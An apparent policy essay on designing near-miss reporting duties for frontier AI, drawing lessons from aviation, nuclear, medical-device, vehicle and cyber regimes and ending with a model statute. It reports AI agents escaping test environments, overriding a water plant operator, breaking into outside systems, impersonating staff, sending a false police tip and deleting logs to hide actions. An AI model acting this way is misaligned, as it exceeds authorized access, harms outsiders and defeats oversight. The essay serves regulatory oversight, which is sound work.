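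To reduce the volume of reports, the FDA let some manufacturers file summaries of familiar malfunctions in a database that doctors couldn't see. Kaiser Health News reported in 2019 that the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers in 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden one. The threshold had worked, since manufacturers reported the malfunctions, but surgeons who checked the public database would have thought the staplers much more reliable than they were.

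### Automated vehicles

The closest American precedent for a harm threshold on AI systems is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which covers self-driving vehicles and those with driver assistance that can both steer and control speed. It requires a report only after a "crash", meaning a physical impact with another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death.

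Companies have five days to report a crash if it kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, sets off an air bag, or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For self-driving vehicles, the five-day rule also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Less serious crashes of self-driving vehicles go into a monthly report.

The 2025 amendment introduced a $1,000 damage threshold for these monthly reports. If a self-driving car is stationary and another car causes $300 of damage to it, the company no longer has to report the crash. It must still report minor damage if its own vehicle hit something or was the only one involved. The threshold exempts small crashes that companies previously had to report, although FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) describes it as an added requirement. The amendment also extended the deadline for reporting fatal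 crashes from one day to five.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency had read thousands of reports since 2021 and found minor "fender bender" cases less likely to be useful. The agency expects about 110 companies to file about 9,100 crash reports a year, plus about 450 updates. It estimates that this will take them 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous version of the reporting requirements. NHTSA started with a broad threshold and narrowed it after seeing which reports it didn't need. An office that starts with a narrow threshold can't learn in the same way which of the reports it never received would have helped.

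NHTSA refused to require reports of near misses because they would increase the burden on companies. It pointed out that it also uses consumer complaints and media reports, and that manufacturers must report any safety defect they find, even if there has been no crash.

On September 22, 2025, a self-driving Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. It hit nobody, so the order apparently didn't require a report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists one media report of the event and none from the manufacturer. The agency opened an investigation in October, and in December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software, according to the NTSB. Investigators are also looking into further school bus incidents in Austin in January 2026.

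That same month, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school. The company told the agency that day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). The order required the company to report that collision, but the agency learned about the school bus in Atlanta because a news outlet covered it, and might never have heard about the same mistake on an empty street.

### Cyber incidents

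In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, to report significant cyber incidents. Operators must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The law excludes an event that "imminently, but not actually, jeopardizes" a computer system or the information on it, so an operator does not have to report an attack it blocks.

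That is a harm threshold, but the harm can be entirely digital. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, proposed a rule in 2024 under which a substantial loss of confidentiality would be enough to require a report. CISA estimated that the rule could cover about 316,000 organizations, which would file some 210,000 reports by 2033.

If AI legislators copied this approach, they could make developers report stolen model weights without using the words "near miss" or "risk", because the law would count the theft itself as a harm. California's law treats theft as a possible cause of harm, so it requires a report only once the theft has led to an injury.

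Older state laws on data breaches show how much a small exemption can hide. Some of these laws excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data. According to research that Wei and Heim cite, companies failed to report thefts in which the criminals also took the encryption key and could read the data. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, perhaps because companies took more care once they had to report.

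In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies had created at least 45 reporting requirements by 2023, some of which duplicated one another. Having so many separate rules makes it harder to combine the data and learn from it.

The table applies each industry's approach to the night with the broken pump, as though legislators had adapted its wording for AI.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Number of reports | Would it cover the night with the broken pump? |
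|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation, mandatory | Death, serious injury, substantial damage or a listed incident | Varies with accidents and listed incidents | Yes, if the list included an agent overriding its operator |
| Danish aviation | Anything that may have influenced safety | 3,617 in 2002 | Yes |
| US nuclear power | A listed event, including a fault that could have disabled a safety function | 165 in 2024 | Probably, because the operator's control failed |
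| US medical devices | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurs | Over 2 million a year | Yes, because the pump would normally be working |
| US automated vehicles | A crash that causes injury or damage | About 9,100 a year, plus updates | Perhaps, because of the spoiled water |
| US critical infrastructure | An actual and substantial cyber incident | About 210,000 expected by 2033 | Probably, if the unauthorized access was substantial |

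### What carries over to AI

A broad reporting threshold is more manageable for AI because there are few frontier developers. Like the NRC, a state office could read every report and quickly set most of them aside. It would still need a minimum for what must be reported, or reports of agents' trivial attempts to exceed their permissions could overwhelm it, as two million device reports overwhelm the FDA.

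Removing names from reports to NASA protects pilots because thousands of others could have written the same report, but there are too few frontier AI developers for this to hide which one reported. Wei and Heim give further reasons to doubt that the ASRS model suits AI. Competition discourages developers from sharing information, AI harms occur across many industries, and AI, unlike aviation, has almost no labor unions to help run a reporting program.

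AI systems also change much faster than reactors. A diesel generator's failure in 2015 may still matter to the same plant ten years later, but an AI developer may have replaced its model before finishing a 60-day report. An early notice followed by a fuller account, as in aviation and nuclear power, therefore makes even more sense for AI.

The threshold also has to be easy to revise. NHTSA has amended its order three times since 2021, and the NTSB added to its list by regulation, without waiting for Congress. In California, only the Legislature can change the definition of a critical safety incident. But frequent changes can make trends harder to compare, which is one reason NHTSA kept its rule on how recently a driving system must have been in use before a crash.

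The NRC's calculations are the hardest to apply to AI. Engineers know roughly how often a diesel generator fails to start, and they agree on the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor core. Nobody has comparable figures for how often an AI agent will override an operator, or an agreed list of the steps that could lead from there to a catastrophe. Analysts also treat failures as largely independent unless they model a shared cause. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both may fail for the same reason.

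A reporting rule doesn't need those probabilities, though. The NRC's duty to report is separate from how it ranks the reports, so a regulator can copy the first without the second. Aviation's list of observable events also works without a risk model. Officials could still sort AI reports roughly, for example by how many safeguards failed and whether any remaining safeguard would have stopped the agent.

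The recurrence test for medical devices may be easier to apply to AI. A developer can put the same model in a simulated water plant a thousand times and count how often it raises the dose. A surgical stapler manufacturer can test more staplers, but it can't repeat the same operation. The results would depend on how realistic the simulation was, and some models may behave differently when they detect a test. Even so, the count would be better evidence than a legal opinion about what "could have" happened.

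AI regulators can't simply copy the openness of NHTSA, which publishes crash data every month with limited redactions, or the NRC, which names the plants in its precursor reports. That openness helps other companies learn. A description of a failed generator rarely helps anyone attack a plant, but a report on an AI agent's escape might help an attacker.

Attackers also make past frequencies a poor guide to future risk. A storm is no more likely to cut a plant's power on a day when its generator is broken, but a thief will look for the day when a developer's security is weakest. And if an agent, unlike a broken generator, can hide what it has done by deleting logs or other means, the number of reports depends partly on how good it is at hiding.

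## Estimating what a threshold lets a regulator learn

A reporting threshold determines how many events a regulator hears about each year, and arithmetic can show roughly how much the regulator could learn from them. Nobody knows the real figures, so the ones in this example are invented. If frontier models in one state have 40 serious near misses a year, like the night with the broken pump, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the state should expect 0.02 catastrophes a year, or one every 50 years.

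### What five quiet years show

Suppose the state's office receives reports only of catastrophes, and five years pass without one. If catastrophes happen independently at an average rate of r a year, the Poisson formula gives the probability of none in t years as e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 0.02 a year, the probability of none in five years is e^(−0.1), or about 90%.

If the models were ten times safer, with 0.002 catastrophes a year, the chance of five years without a catastrophe would be e^(−0.01), or 99%. An official should therefore expect no catastrophe in five years at either rate. After five such years, an official who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would be only 52% confident in the safer one. To reject the more dangerous rate with 95% confidence, a common scientific standard, the official would need about 150 years without a catastrophe.

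By the same standard, five years without a catastrophe do rule out a rate above 0.6 a year, or one every 20 months. That is worth knowing, but few people would have thought such a high rate likely.

California's harm threshold lets a regulator learn more than this, because it requires a report when loss of control injures even one person. Suppose the state also averages two such injuries a year. The probability of a year without any would be 14%, and of two such years in a row, 2%. Two blank annual summaries would therefore be decent evidence that reportable injuries are rarer than two a year, or else that developers aren't finding or reporting them. Safety researchers have argued for decades about whether few injuries also mean a low risk of catastrophe.

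### How soon a change would show

Suppose a new generation of models doubles the number of near misses from 40 a year to 80. A yearly count that averages 40 varies by chance, but it usually stays between about 28 and 52, and the chance of it reaching 80 is less than one in 10 million. Officials wouldn't need the whole year to notice the increase. At the old rate, they would expect ten reports in the first three months, and 20 or more would occur only about once in 300 such periods.

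If injuries doubled from two to four a year, the change would be much harder to see, since chance alone would produce four or more in one year out of seven. A regulator would need about three years of doubled injuries before chance became an unlikely explanation. If catastrophes doubled from 0.02 to 0.04 a year, 96% of years would still have none.

Near-miss counts are less useful for detecting small changes. If the average is 40 a year, chance alone produces 50 or more in about 7% of years, so officials couldn't be confident after one year that a 25% rise was real.

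The formula also assumes that near misses are independent, but thousands of copies of a model can share one flaw. An office could count the Hugging Face breach, which about 700 agents joined, as one event or as 700. If near misses always came in groups of five, the office would in effect be counting eight groups a year. The number of groups would double by chance about once in 120 years, so a doubling would still stand out, but much less than if near misses were independent.

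### Testing the example

The 1 in 2,000 chance is the weakest figure. If it were 1 in 200, the same 40 near misses a year would imply a catastrophe every five years; at 1 in 20,000, they would imply one every 500 years. The office would receive 40 reports a year in both cases. Officials would notice a doubling just as quickly and know that the danger had probably doubled, but not whether it had been negligible or alarming to begin with.

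Experience reduces this uncertainty slowly. Five years would bring 200 near misses. If each had a 1 in 200 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the chance that none did would be 37%. If each had a 1 in 20,000 chance, it would be 99%. Sandman (2014), in *Interpreting Near Misses*, thinks such uncertainty explains why safety professionals and other people see near misses differently, though he knows of no study that tests the idea. A professional who knows how often near misses turn into accidents treats each one as a warning, while someone who doesn't know can reasonably treat each harmless one as further evidence that accidents are rare.

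Nobody knows this ratio for AI, so the second view is legitimate. But it offers little reassurance, because 200 harmless near misses rule out only a chance of harm above about 1 in 67 per near miss.

The ratio can also change. Suppose developers fix the easy faults and near misses fall from 40 to 30 a year, but newer models have access to more dangerous equipment and the chance of catastrophe per near miss rises to 1 in 200. The expected number of catastrophes would rise from 0.02 to 0.15 a year, while a chart of near misses would show an improvement.

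Suppose next that developers report only half of the 40. If the true number doubles and the share reported stays at half, the count rises from 20 to 40, an increase that chance alone would produce less than once in 10,000 years. An office that multiplied 20 by 1 in 2,000 would estimate the danger at half its true size, but that error is small compared with the uncertainty about the 1 in 2,000.

A change in the share of near misses that developers report does more damage. If near misses double from 40 to 80 but the share reported falls from half to a quarter, perhaps because a prosecution has made developers' lawyers more cautious, the office receives 20 reports in both years. The unreported events may also be the most serious, since developers have the most reason to withhold those. Losing them could remove most of the useful information, because a few events can account for most of the danger,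 as the Accident Sequence Precursor program found at nuclear plants.

Finally, suppose the number of near misses stays at 40, but better monitoring raises the share that developers find and report from 50% to 90%. Reports rise from 20 to 36 even though the danger hasn't changed, and chance alone would produce a count that high less than once in 1,000 years.

A regulator can estimate how many near misses a developer overlooks by having two parties search the same logs separately. If the developer finds 24 near misses, an outside auditor finds 20, and 12 are on both lists, the auditor found half of the developer's 24. That suggests the auditor's 20 are also about half of the total, which would be 40. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. The estimate will be too low if both parties tend to miss the same events, as they would if an agent had deleted the log entries.

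### The cost of reading the reports

A broader threshold would bring in more reports. If the office received 2,000 a year and spent six hours on each, it would need 12,000 hours of work, or about seven full-time employees working about 1,750 hours a year each. They would cost around $1.75 million a year, based on the California Department of Justice's estimate for SB 53 of about $2 million for eight staff.

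The office could manage with far fewer people if it sorted the reports first. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 2,000 reports, then six hours on each of the most worrying tenth, would take about 1,870 hours, or slightly more than a year's work for one person.

Whether a seven-person office would be worth the money depends on the same doubtful figure, the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe. California's definition of catastrophic risk uses a property-damage figure of $1 billion. At 0.02 catastrophes a year, the expected loss is $20 million a year, so the office would pay for itself if it prevented about one catastrophe in 11. If each near miss had only a 1 in 20,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the office would have to prevent nearly nine in ten catastrophes to break even, while at 1 in 200 it would have to prevent fewer than one in 100. These calculations leave out deaths,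 injuries and developers' costs.

A very broad threshold can also hide the change officials are looking for. Suppose only 40 of the 2,000 reports concern serious near misses, and only those double. The table shows one year's reports under four thresholds.

| What developers report | Reports in a normal year | Reports after the danger doubles | Chance of a count that high by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
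| Catastrophes only | 0.02 | 0.04 | Too few events to tell |
| Injuries | 2 | 4 | 14% |
| Serious near misses | 40 | 80 | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| Every irregularity, unsorted | 2,000 | 2,040 | 19% |

An office that counted all 2,000 reports together would therefore be slightly worse at noticing the doubling than one that counted only injuries. It could avoid this by counting serious near misses separately, but someone would have to read the reports closely enough to sort them.

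### Do small accidents predict large ones?

The example assumes that near misses and catastrophes rise and fall together. The best-known version of that claim comes from H. W. Heinrich, whose *Industrial Accident Prevention* appeared in four editions between 1931 and 1959. He estimated that out of every 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. People usually draw this as a triangle with the harmless accidents at the base. Many safety managers concluded that reducing the accidents at the base would reduce serious injuries in proportion.

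Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, calls that conclusion a myth. He couldn't find Heinrich's original data, and neither could the co-author of a later edition, so nobody can check the ratio. Heinrich also changed his description of the 330 accidents without explanation. In the first edition they all had the same cause, but by the third they were "of the same kind and involving the same person". Manuele imagines a construction worker who backs into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. Under Heinrich's ratio, the worker would have a 10 in 11 chance of suffering no injury.

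A regulator would learn little about catastrophes even from a correct ratio. Heinrich counted an injury as "major" if the employer reported it to an insurer or the state compensation commissioner, and most of those injuries were not fractures. Insurance records also suggest that minor and serious injuries don't fall at the same pace. Manuele compares American workers' compensation claims in 1999 and 2003 and finds that, in percentage terms, claims above $50,000 fell about a fifth as much as claims below $2,000. Because large claims did fall, this is evidence against a fixed proportion but doesn't rule out a connection.

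The long-run trend looks similar. According to EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle*, the rate of injuries and illnesses that American employers had to record fell from 8.5 per 200,000 working hours in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016. Yet 5,190 workers died in 2016, the most in eight years. Comparing a rate with a count exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the number of deaths tends to grow with the workforce.

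Yorio and Moore (2018) ran a much better test in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, using records from 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012 to see whether the incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there the next. American mines must report certain dangerous events, such as an unplanned roof fall or a fire that burns for more than 30 minutes, even if nobody gets hurt.

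These harmless events distinguished mines where someone died from other mines better than ordinary injuries did. Mines where someone died had averaged 1.21 such events per 200,000 working hours the year before, nearly seven times the 0.18 at other mines. Their rate of injuries that kept someone off work or on restricted duty was only about twice as high.

Yorio and Moore then controlled for hours worked and for the other kinds of incident. Each permanently disabling injury raised the odds of a death the following year by 37%. Each harmless event raised them by 2%, so ten more harmless events would raise them by about 22%. Less serious injuries no longer had a statistically clear effect.

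The result has weaknesses. The estimated effect of the less serious injuries was 1%, so the gap between them and the harmless events could be due to chance. The statistical model also didn't control for the type of mine. Underground coal mines are more prone to roof falls than gravel pits and probably more dangerous in other ways too, which could explain part of the link. A later analysis of data from the same agency, *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), also found that less severe incidents can predict deaths the following year, but with significant caveats.

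Still, the mining data are fairly good evidence for requiring reports of specific dangerous events, but little support for collecting every minor mishap. Manuele allows a similar exception, since he thinks frequent accidents may predict severe ones if they involve a high-energy source, such as electricity or heavy vehicles. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to high energy is probably what the agent can control, so one that exceeds its permissions in a chlorine controller deserves more attention than one that does so in a shared calendar.

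### Injury rates at BP

A falling injury rate can be misleading. On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP set up an independent panel to examine safety management at its five American refineries. The panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls, from process safety, which concerns fires, explosions and toxic releases from the plant.

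BP had significantly improved its personal injury rates before the explosion. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel said in a statement quoted by CBS News that the company "mistakenly interpreted" this improvement as a sign that its process safety was acceptable. The U.S. Department of Energy (2007) warned its own staff about the same finding, writing that BP's reliance on injury rates had created "a false sense of confidence". The panel (2007) added that a long period without a process accident can itself breed complacency.

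Handrails and better boots prevent falls but do nothing about a faulty pressure valve. DNV, a risk management company, claimed in a 2004 bulletin that Manuele quotes that when companies manage small incidents well, their rate of major accidents stays the same or even rises slightly.

California could repeat BP's mistake by treating a low number of injuries as evidence that catastrophe is unlikely. If a warehouse company pads the arms of its AI-controlled robots, fewer workers will bruise their hands when a model escapes its limits. Cal OES will then receive fewer reports, even though the model escapes just as often. After Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on BP to improve its incident reporting and adopt new indicators of safety performance.

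### When near misses reassure people

A regulator that receives the right reports may still draw the wrong lesson from them. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure.

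In a second set of studies, people who had information about near misses chose a riskier option than people who didn't. The supplementary material for one experiment shows that Dillon and Tinsley gave this information to only one group, in an extra paragraph. The near misses made people feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, so people were not simply drawing the reasonable inference that Sandman describes.

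Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this, since a later study of floods and hurricanes found the same tendency in professional risk experts, according to Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*. In a real case at NASA, foam struck the space shuttle on at least seven launches before it fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*.

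How a near miss is described affects how people respond to it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) tested this with decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur, but they were more willing to take precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. Sandman reads this research less optimistically. He says emphasizing luck only returns people to the level of caution they would have had without hearing about the near miss.

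This is a risk for any office that reads 40 near-miss reports a year and never sees a catastrophe. After five years, its staff may feel much safer than the evidence justifies. The same incident could be truthfully reported as "no customers were affected" or as "the water stayed in the plant only because a pump was under repair." The first description encourages that feeling of safety, while the second makes the danger plain.

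### When to count and when to investigate

Counts can show whether a familiar kind of event has become more or less common. An office could use them to check whether agents override operators more often after a new model's release, or whether a fix that every developer installed has worked. It could also compare developers, if it knew how much people used each model. All of these uses require the event to be fairly common, and its definition and the quality of detection to stay roughly the same.

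A count of incidents doesn't show how close each one came to catastrophe. On the night with the broken pump, the town was safe only because the pump was out of service. If that happens one day in 50, a repeat would send overdosed water to the town 98% of the time. Suppose an agent at a second plant raises the dose in the same way, but the water is stopped by an automatic shut-off that works 99 times in 100. A repeat there would have a 1% chance of reaching people. Each incident adds one to the count, although a repeat of the first would be 98 times as likely to reach people. To tell them apart, an engineer needs an account of which safeguards failed and which remained.

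A regulator can learn about a kind of failure that has never happened before only from a detailed account, because there is no earlier count to compare it with. A single such event can change an official's mind more than years without one. Suppose an official is 95% sure that a certain agent overrides its operator about once in 10,000 days of use, and thinks there is a 5% chance that it does so once in 100 days. If the agent overrides an operator within the first 100 days, the official should raise the probability of the higher rate to about 77%. That conclusion depends heavily on the official's starting beliefs, and on a report detailed enough to show that the agent did override the operator and that the cause wasn't, say, a faulty sensor.

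## Drafting and running a near-miss duty

On September 18, 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to California law, including how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 16. It recommends wider reporting and cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the recommendations aren't binding, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will move quickly with the Legislature to put "full incident reporting" into law.

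Congress's 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents left an agency to work out much of the wording, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. A legislature can avoid this delay by writing a definition that applies from the first day and letting an agency revise it.

### Which events to list

A drafter can list kinds of event, describe an outcome, or require reports of anything worrying. A list is the easiest to apply, because an engineer can check an event against it at any hour without calling a lawyer. But it leaves out events nobody foresaw, and few drafters in 2025 would have thought of an AI model sending a false tip to the police.

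A list of hacking events alone would be too short. According to National Law Review, the federal agencies' voluntary practices give other examples of control incidents, such as agents operating machinery in unauthorized ways, contacting outsiders or making payments without permission. The best compromise is probably a short list that the office can add to, with a general item for serious surprises.

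If the list is too narrow, the office will keep learning about incidents from the news. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half the incidents reached an outside party. The office could find gaps in its list by comparing such a count with its own files.

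If the list is too broad, the office will receive thousands of reports about agents that tried to open a forbidden folder and failed. It can prevent most of this over-reporting by requiring reports only when the agent succeeds.

### How much risk to require

California's deception clause requires "materially increased catastrophic risk", while the first RAISE Act required evidence of an increased risk. A drafter could also borrow the medical-device test, which covers malfunctions that would be likely to injure someone if they happened again, or include no risk requirement.

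A risk test filters out trivial events, but it lets the developer decide whether an event involving its own model is risky enough to report. The drafter can leave the test out for events that are nearly always serious, such as the theft of model weights. A general item needs a test, and the medical-device test is the easiest to apply because the developer considers what would happen if the same event recurred instead of guessing whether it could lead to a catastrophe.

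If the reporting threshold is too high, developers file no reports, just as they would if there were no incidents. To distinguish the two cases, the law could require a developer to write a one-page note whenever its staff consider an event and decide not to report it, and an auditor could read a sample of these notes. If many of them conclude that a break-in was "not material", either the threshold is too high or the developer is judging its own incidents too leniently. If the threshold is too low, there will be no notes, because the developer's lawyers will have decided to report everything.

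### Tests, training and internal use

Nearly all the incidents that became public in 2026 began in training or testing, and GovAI recommends covering both, along with internal use. Developers do have a good argument for excluding tests, since they may test less if they have to file a report every time they get a model to misbehave.

SB 53's deception clause excludes only behavior that a test was designed to elicit, which could lead to disputes about what the designers intended. A drafter can avoid many of these disputes by making the duty also depend on where the effects occurred. A model's break-in at a real power station should be reported whatever the purpose of the test, but a planned break-in at a mock one need not be. Network logs can usually show which one the model broke into.

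If the exclusion is too broad, developers will relabel incidents as tests. A company could call its everyday use of an in-house agent an "ongoing evaluation", for example. The law can make this harder by applying the exclusion only to a test with a written plan, dated before the event, that describes the behavior the testers hoped to provoke. Officials should also be suspicious if the share of incidents that a developer attributes to tests rises year after year without an increase in its testing.

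### When the deadline starts

A deadline that starts when the developer determines that a reportable incident occurred produces more accurate reports, because the developer has finished investigating by then. But it also lets the developer choose when to finish. At the hearing on August 10, three weeks after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's witness still couldn't classify the incident in legal terms.

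California's "discovering" is harder to postpone but ambiguous, since a developer may discover an event well before it discovers that the event qualifies. "Reasonable belief" is the best of the three standards because officials can check it against the facts the developer had. Its weakness is that after a disaster, every ignored alert looks like a good reason for belief.

OpenAI made the connection on July 20, 2026. Counted from then, a 72-hour deadline would have ended on July 23, and a 15-day deadline on August 4, two weeks after the public learned of OpenAI's role.

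When the reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. The table shows when a report would have been due from four possible starting points, assuming the event was reportable. The last row is based on the assumption that OpenAI made its determination on the day it published its technical report.

| Starting point | Date | Due under 72 hours | Due under 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
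| Staff open an incident after agents crash internal software | July 5 | July 8 | July 20 |
| Monitoring raises an alert | July 19 | July 22 | August 3 |
| OpenAI discovers its agents' role in the attack | July 20 | July 23 | August 4 |
| OpenAI makes a formal determination | August 26 | August 29 | September 10 |

If the reporting period had started on July 5, a report due on July 8 would have reached officials two days before an agent found the Hugging Face credentials. A 15-day report would have been due a week after the attack ended. The July 5 start is debatable, though, because the leaders who handled that incident didn't understand what the agents' messages meant.

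To catch developers that take too long to decide an event is reportable, an office needs each report to give the date of the first internal alert and the date of that decision. If the gap between the two grows from days to weeks, the developer is probably using its investigation to delay the report. California asks only for the date of the incident.

### When someone else notices first

Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. In another case, the developer may not have been involved. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how Trajectory Labs, a firm that evaluates AI models, gave agents an impossible task in October and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization, where they tried to break into the database and impersonated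 Epoch staff. Trajectory moved them to a local copy of the site, but they twice found their way back to the real one. Both organizations published accounts, although no regulator required them to.

A duty that applies only to developers is simple because there are few of them, but the developer may not have the records of an incident. Trajectory was running the agents and had the records, not the developer. Developers see even less of how open-weight models are used, because anyone can download and run them. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) therefore want reporting duties to cover the whole chain of companies that deploy a model.

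Requiring victims to report would burden people who did nothing wrong and often can't tell whose agent attacked them. A better rule would require whoever was running the model to tell both the developer and the office, and allow victims to report if they wish. A victim's message to the developer would then count as one of the facts that can support a reasonable belief. Contracts could impose some of these reporting duties. Participants in a federal workshop in May called for stronger contract terms on incident notices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

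Evaluators would need protection too. SB 53 doesn't protect them from retaliation if they report a developer, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with labs so that the labs keep working with them, CalMatters reported.

If the law leaves it unclear who must report, each party will assume another has done it. The office will then have no report of an incident that is described in detail on a victim's website. Duplicate reports are a much smaller problem, since staff can give them the same case number.

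### A clause in three tiers

The following illustrative clause puts these choices together:

> (1) A frontier developer shall report to the Office within 24 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that:
>
> (A) a frontier model materially contributed to a death or bodily injury by acting outside its limits, or by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or
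>
> (B) a frontier model is acting outside its limits, and nobody has confirmed that it has stopped.
>
> (2) A frontier developer shall report to the Office within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that:
>
> (A) a frontier model acting outside its limits gained access to an outsider's computer system or equipment;
>
> (B) a frontier model's weights left the developer's control without its permission; or
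>
> (C) a frontier model acting outside its limits affected an outsider in another way that would likely cause death or bodily injury if it happened again under normal conditions.
>
> (3) By the 15th of each month, a frontier developer shall send the Office a log of every other event it discovered in the previous month in which a frontier model acted outside its limits, including events that a safeguard contained. For each event, the developer shall state what the model did and what stopped it.
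>
> (4) A model acts outside its limits when it takes a significant action that neither its developer nor its user authorized. An outsider is anyone except the developer and the contractors running the model for it.
>
> (5) This section applies to public use, internal use, training and testing. It does not apply to behavior that testers sought to elicit under a written test plan and that stayed inside the test environment.
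>
> (6) The Office may add events to paragraph (2) by rule.

The developer would have had to report the night with the broken pump at the water plant within 72 hours of learning about it, because the agent got into the utility's controller without permission. If the developer had known while the agent was still overriding the operator, the 24-hour deadline would have applied. The 72-hour deadline also applies to the contractor's theft of weights. The in-house agent that saved a password and deleted the log entry goes into the monthly log. So does an attack that the developer's own alarm stopped, which is often the best evidence of which safeguards work.

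The clause uses "authorized" rather than "instructed" because nobody had authorized Anthropic's three breaches, even if the models were following instructions. The wording also covers an agent that a criminal has hijacked, which the federal definition of a control incident leaves out.

"Significant" is the weakest word in the clause because developers will disagree about what it means until the office publishes examples. Without it, though, the log would fill up with trivial actions. The clause covers only frontier developers, so a duty for evaluators and other companies that run these models would need its own paragraph.

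Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes California's quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. These are a small precedent for the log, although they summarize a developer's opinions about risk and the log would record events.

### Two cases under the clause

OpenAI's agents first reached the internet on May 26, and an internal team noticed in late May. Judged on its own, that first escape would have gone into the May log, due on June 15, because the agents hadn't entered anyone's systems. That deadline was 25 days before an agent found the Hugging Face credentials. The clause requires a monthly log because a quarterly one, due 15 days after the end of June, would have arrived on July 15, two days after the attack ended. Even a monthly log would have helped only if the team had told whoever compiled it about the escape.

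When the monitoring alert came on July 19, agents had administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI would have had to file an urgent report by July 20 unless it could immediately confirm that the agents had stopped. The access to Hugging Face's servers would have fallen under the 72-hour deadline, with a report due by July 23. The agents had left the test environment and entered another company's systems, so there would have been no argument about deception, catastrophic risk or the purpose of the test.

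The clause deals less well with the false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police. The model sent it on July 18, and according to TechRadar it went undetected for 72 days, until about September 28. Anyone can send the police a tip, so the model didn't gain unauthorized access to anything. The general item might apply, but most false tips probably injure no one, so Anthropic could reasonably say that a repeat wouldn't be "likely" to injure anyone. It would then put the event in the September log, due October 15, instead of reporting it by October 1.

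The office could add false reports to emergency services to the list, but only after this case showed the need. The police would benefit more from a separate duty to tell affected outsiders immediately, which the federal practices recommend.

No reporting deadline starts before the developer detects the event, so a drafter who wants earlier reports also needs to require developers to look for such events. If the law had required developers to review the records of any internet-connected test within 14 days of each action, and the review had worked, Anthropic would have found the tip by August 1. Even with a 72-hour deadline, its report would have been due by August 4.

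### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI made seven recommendations in its policy brief of September 18:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to tell whose agent was responsible;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
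6. pilot safe harbors, meaning legal protection for developers that report early and candidly;
7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do, and share the lessons across the industry.

The three-tier clause covers near misses and incidents in training, testing and internal use. A reporting duty will achieve much less without the other recommendations, which concern the arrangements surrounding the report.

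Better attribution would have helped in July. If Hugging Face had identified the agents as OpenAI's and told the company on July 16, a 72-hour deadline would have ended on July 19, before OpenAI actually realized the agents were its own. But an agent evading detection may drop any label it carries, so identification has to rely on something the agent can't alter, such as the account or network it uses.

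The recommendation on data is urgent because evidence disappears. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach and that Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Companies typically keep logs for 90 days, so the three companies may have deleted theirs by then. Investigators can't simply rerun the model either, because it may behave differently under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's account of the federal workshop.

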